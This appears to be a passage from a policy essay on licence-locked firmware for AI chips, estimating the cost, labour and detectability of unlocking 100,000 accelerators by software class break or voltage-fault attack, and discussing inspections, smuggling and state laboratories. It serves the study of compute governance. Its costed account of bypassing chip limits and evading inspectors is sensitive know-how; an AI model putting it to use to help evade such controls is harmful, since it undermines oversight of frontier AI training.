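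The company also needs future chips, software and support from a small number of suppliers, much as IBM's customers depended on IBM. O'Gara and colleagues write that only a handful of organisations work at the frontier, typically with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. These organisations are much easier to threaten than millions of gamers.

Smugglers and governments that the regulator would refuse to license, however, would gain close to $30,000 per chip by unlocking it, because an unlicensed chip is almost worthless to them and an unlocked one is worth its full price. Legal threats may do little to deter them.

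The premise about skill is easier to accept. AleksandarK reports in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* that even Lapsus$ stole source code for Nvidia's drivers and firmware. A national intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, and source code makes mistakes in signed firmware much easier to find. Ansari worries more that governments could plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

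### Unlocking 100,000 accelerators

Some physical attacks may scale, though defenders of chip limits often argue that they do not. Ansari calls it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, even for very capable attackers. That may be true of attacks that cut into the silicon, but the voltage-fault method used on the CMP 170HX required only about $10 of parts and up to 15 hours per card.

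Suppose an attacker has the 100,000 chips from the previous example. Finding either a software flaw or a physical method costs $10 million. Each technician costs $50 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year.

- **Software class break:** installation takes six minutes per chip. It fails on 1 percent of chips, each of which needs another hour of work, and ruins none.
- **Physical method, slow:** each chip takes 15 hours and $10 of parts, and 10 percent of chips are ruined.
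- **Physical method, practised:** each chip takes two hours and $10 of parts, and 2 percent are ruined.

| | Software | Physical, slow | Physical, practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 11,000 | 1,500,000 | 200,000 |
| Time with 500 technicians | 3 working days | 18 months | 10 weeks |
| Labour and parts | $0.6 million | $76 million | $11 million |
| Value of ruined chips | $0 | $300 million | $60 million |
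| Total, with the search | $10.6 million | $386 million | $81 million |
| Share of the chips' value | 0.4% | 12.9% | 2.7% |

The physical method costs 8 to 36 times as much as the software one, but even its slow version costs less than 13 percent of what the chips are worth, which someone who could not otherwise use them would pay. Most of the expense comes from ruined chips, so a chip maker could deter attackers more by making tampering more likely to destroy the chip than by making tampering slower. If half the chips failed, the loss would be $1.5 billion.

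These figures leave out some difficulties, such as the close spacing and heavy cooling equipment in a large cluster, which could make its accelerators slower to reach than a single mining card. But Petrie's 2025 design aims to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. At that smaller scale, even the slow physical method would cost less than $50 million, including the search, unless the chip had much better defences than the CMP 170HX.

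#### A fault that must be repeated

A temporary fault would be more of a burden, because an attacker would have to repeat it whenever a chip restarted. The attack on the original Xbox One would take just under three hours per start, on average. If each accelerator had its own automated device running such an attack, the slowest of 100,000 chips would take about 36 hours to start after a power cut. An attacker could tolerate that delay a few times a year. Attaching and maintaining 100,000 devices would probably be a bigger obstacle.

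#### Keeping the work secret

Labour matters more for secrecy than for cost. Suppose each technician has a 0.5 percent chance per year of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The software installation takes 5.5 person-years, which gives a 3 percent chance that someone reports it. The practised physical method takes 100 person-years and gives a 39 percent chance, and the slow physical method takes 750 person-years and gives a 98 percent chance.

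The people who later run the forbidden training would also know about it, so the true risk is higher in all three cases. But a physical method is much harder to hide than a software one. A regulator should worry more about a cheap class break than about a costly attack on individual chips. Firmware licensing is the version of the proposal most vulnerable to class breaks.

### Noticing a bypass in a data centre

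A large AI cluster is much harder to hide than a mining program. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Ansari considers power monitoring and physical inspections ready to use now. Inspectors cannot tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power readings alone, so they would still have to examine the chips or the company's records.

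A physical bypass could leave wires, broken seals or altered fuses. A software bypass might leave nothing visible, and a chip running an attacker's code could misreport its firmware. Inspectors could instead withhold a licence from a few chips and see whether they stop working. If the limit no longer worked on half the chips in a cluster, a random sample of ten would include at least one of those chips 99.9 percent of the time. But an owner who had used a software bypass might restore the official firmware before the inspectors arrived, so the visits would have to be unannounced.

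Spreading the chips among many small sites would make them harder to find. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training.

#### Smuggled chips

Inspections help only where inspectors can go and the chips are not moved afterwards. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Collecting 100,000 chips would take about 42 shipments of that size. But if the 2,400 chips were H100s, they could reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in four months.

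Licensing would make this kind of smuggling less attractive. Today a smuggled chip works as well as any other. Petrie points out that a regulator could stop issuing licences for chips that were missing at a later inspection, and those chips would soon stop working unless the smuggler had a way to bypass the limit. A published class break would provide one at almost no cost.

#### State laboratories

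A government can keep inspectors out of its own laboratories, protect the engineers who alter the chips and pay for expensive mistakes. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes attackers who fear discovery from those who are indifferent to it. Evidence of tampering is of little use against a government of the second kind. The paper argues that existing chip protections need considerable strengthening before anyone relies on them against determined opponents.

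Many governments would mind being caught bypassing a chip limit. Ansari compares the proposals to nuclear inspections, which do not make cheating impossible but are meant to reveal it in time for other countries to respond. A chip limit could serve the same purpose in a treaty if its members admitted inspectors and expected consequences for breaking the rules. Without those conditions, the argument that a limit would fail is largely right about firmware on existing chips. A state that kept a software flaw secret could use it to unlock all its chips in days, and other countries might find out only from the models it trained.
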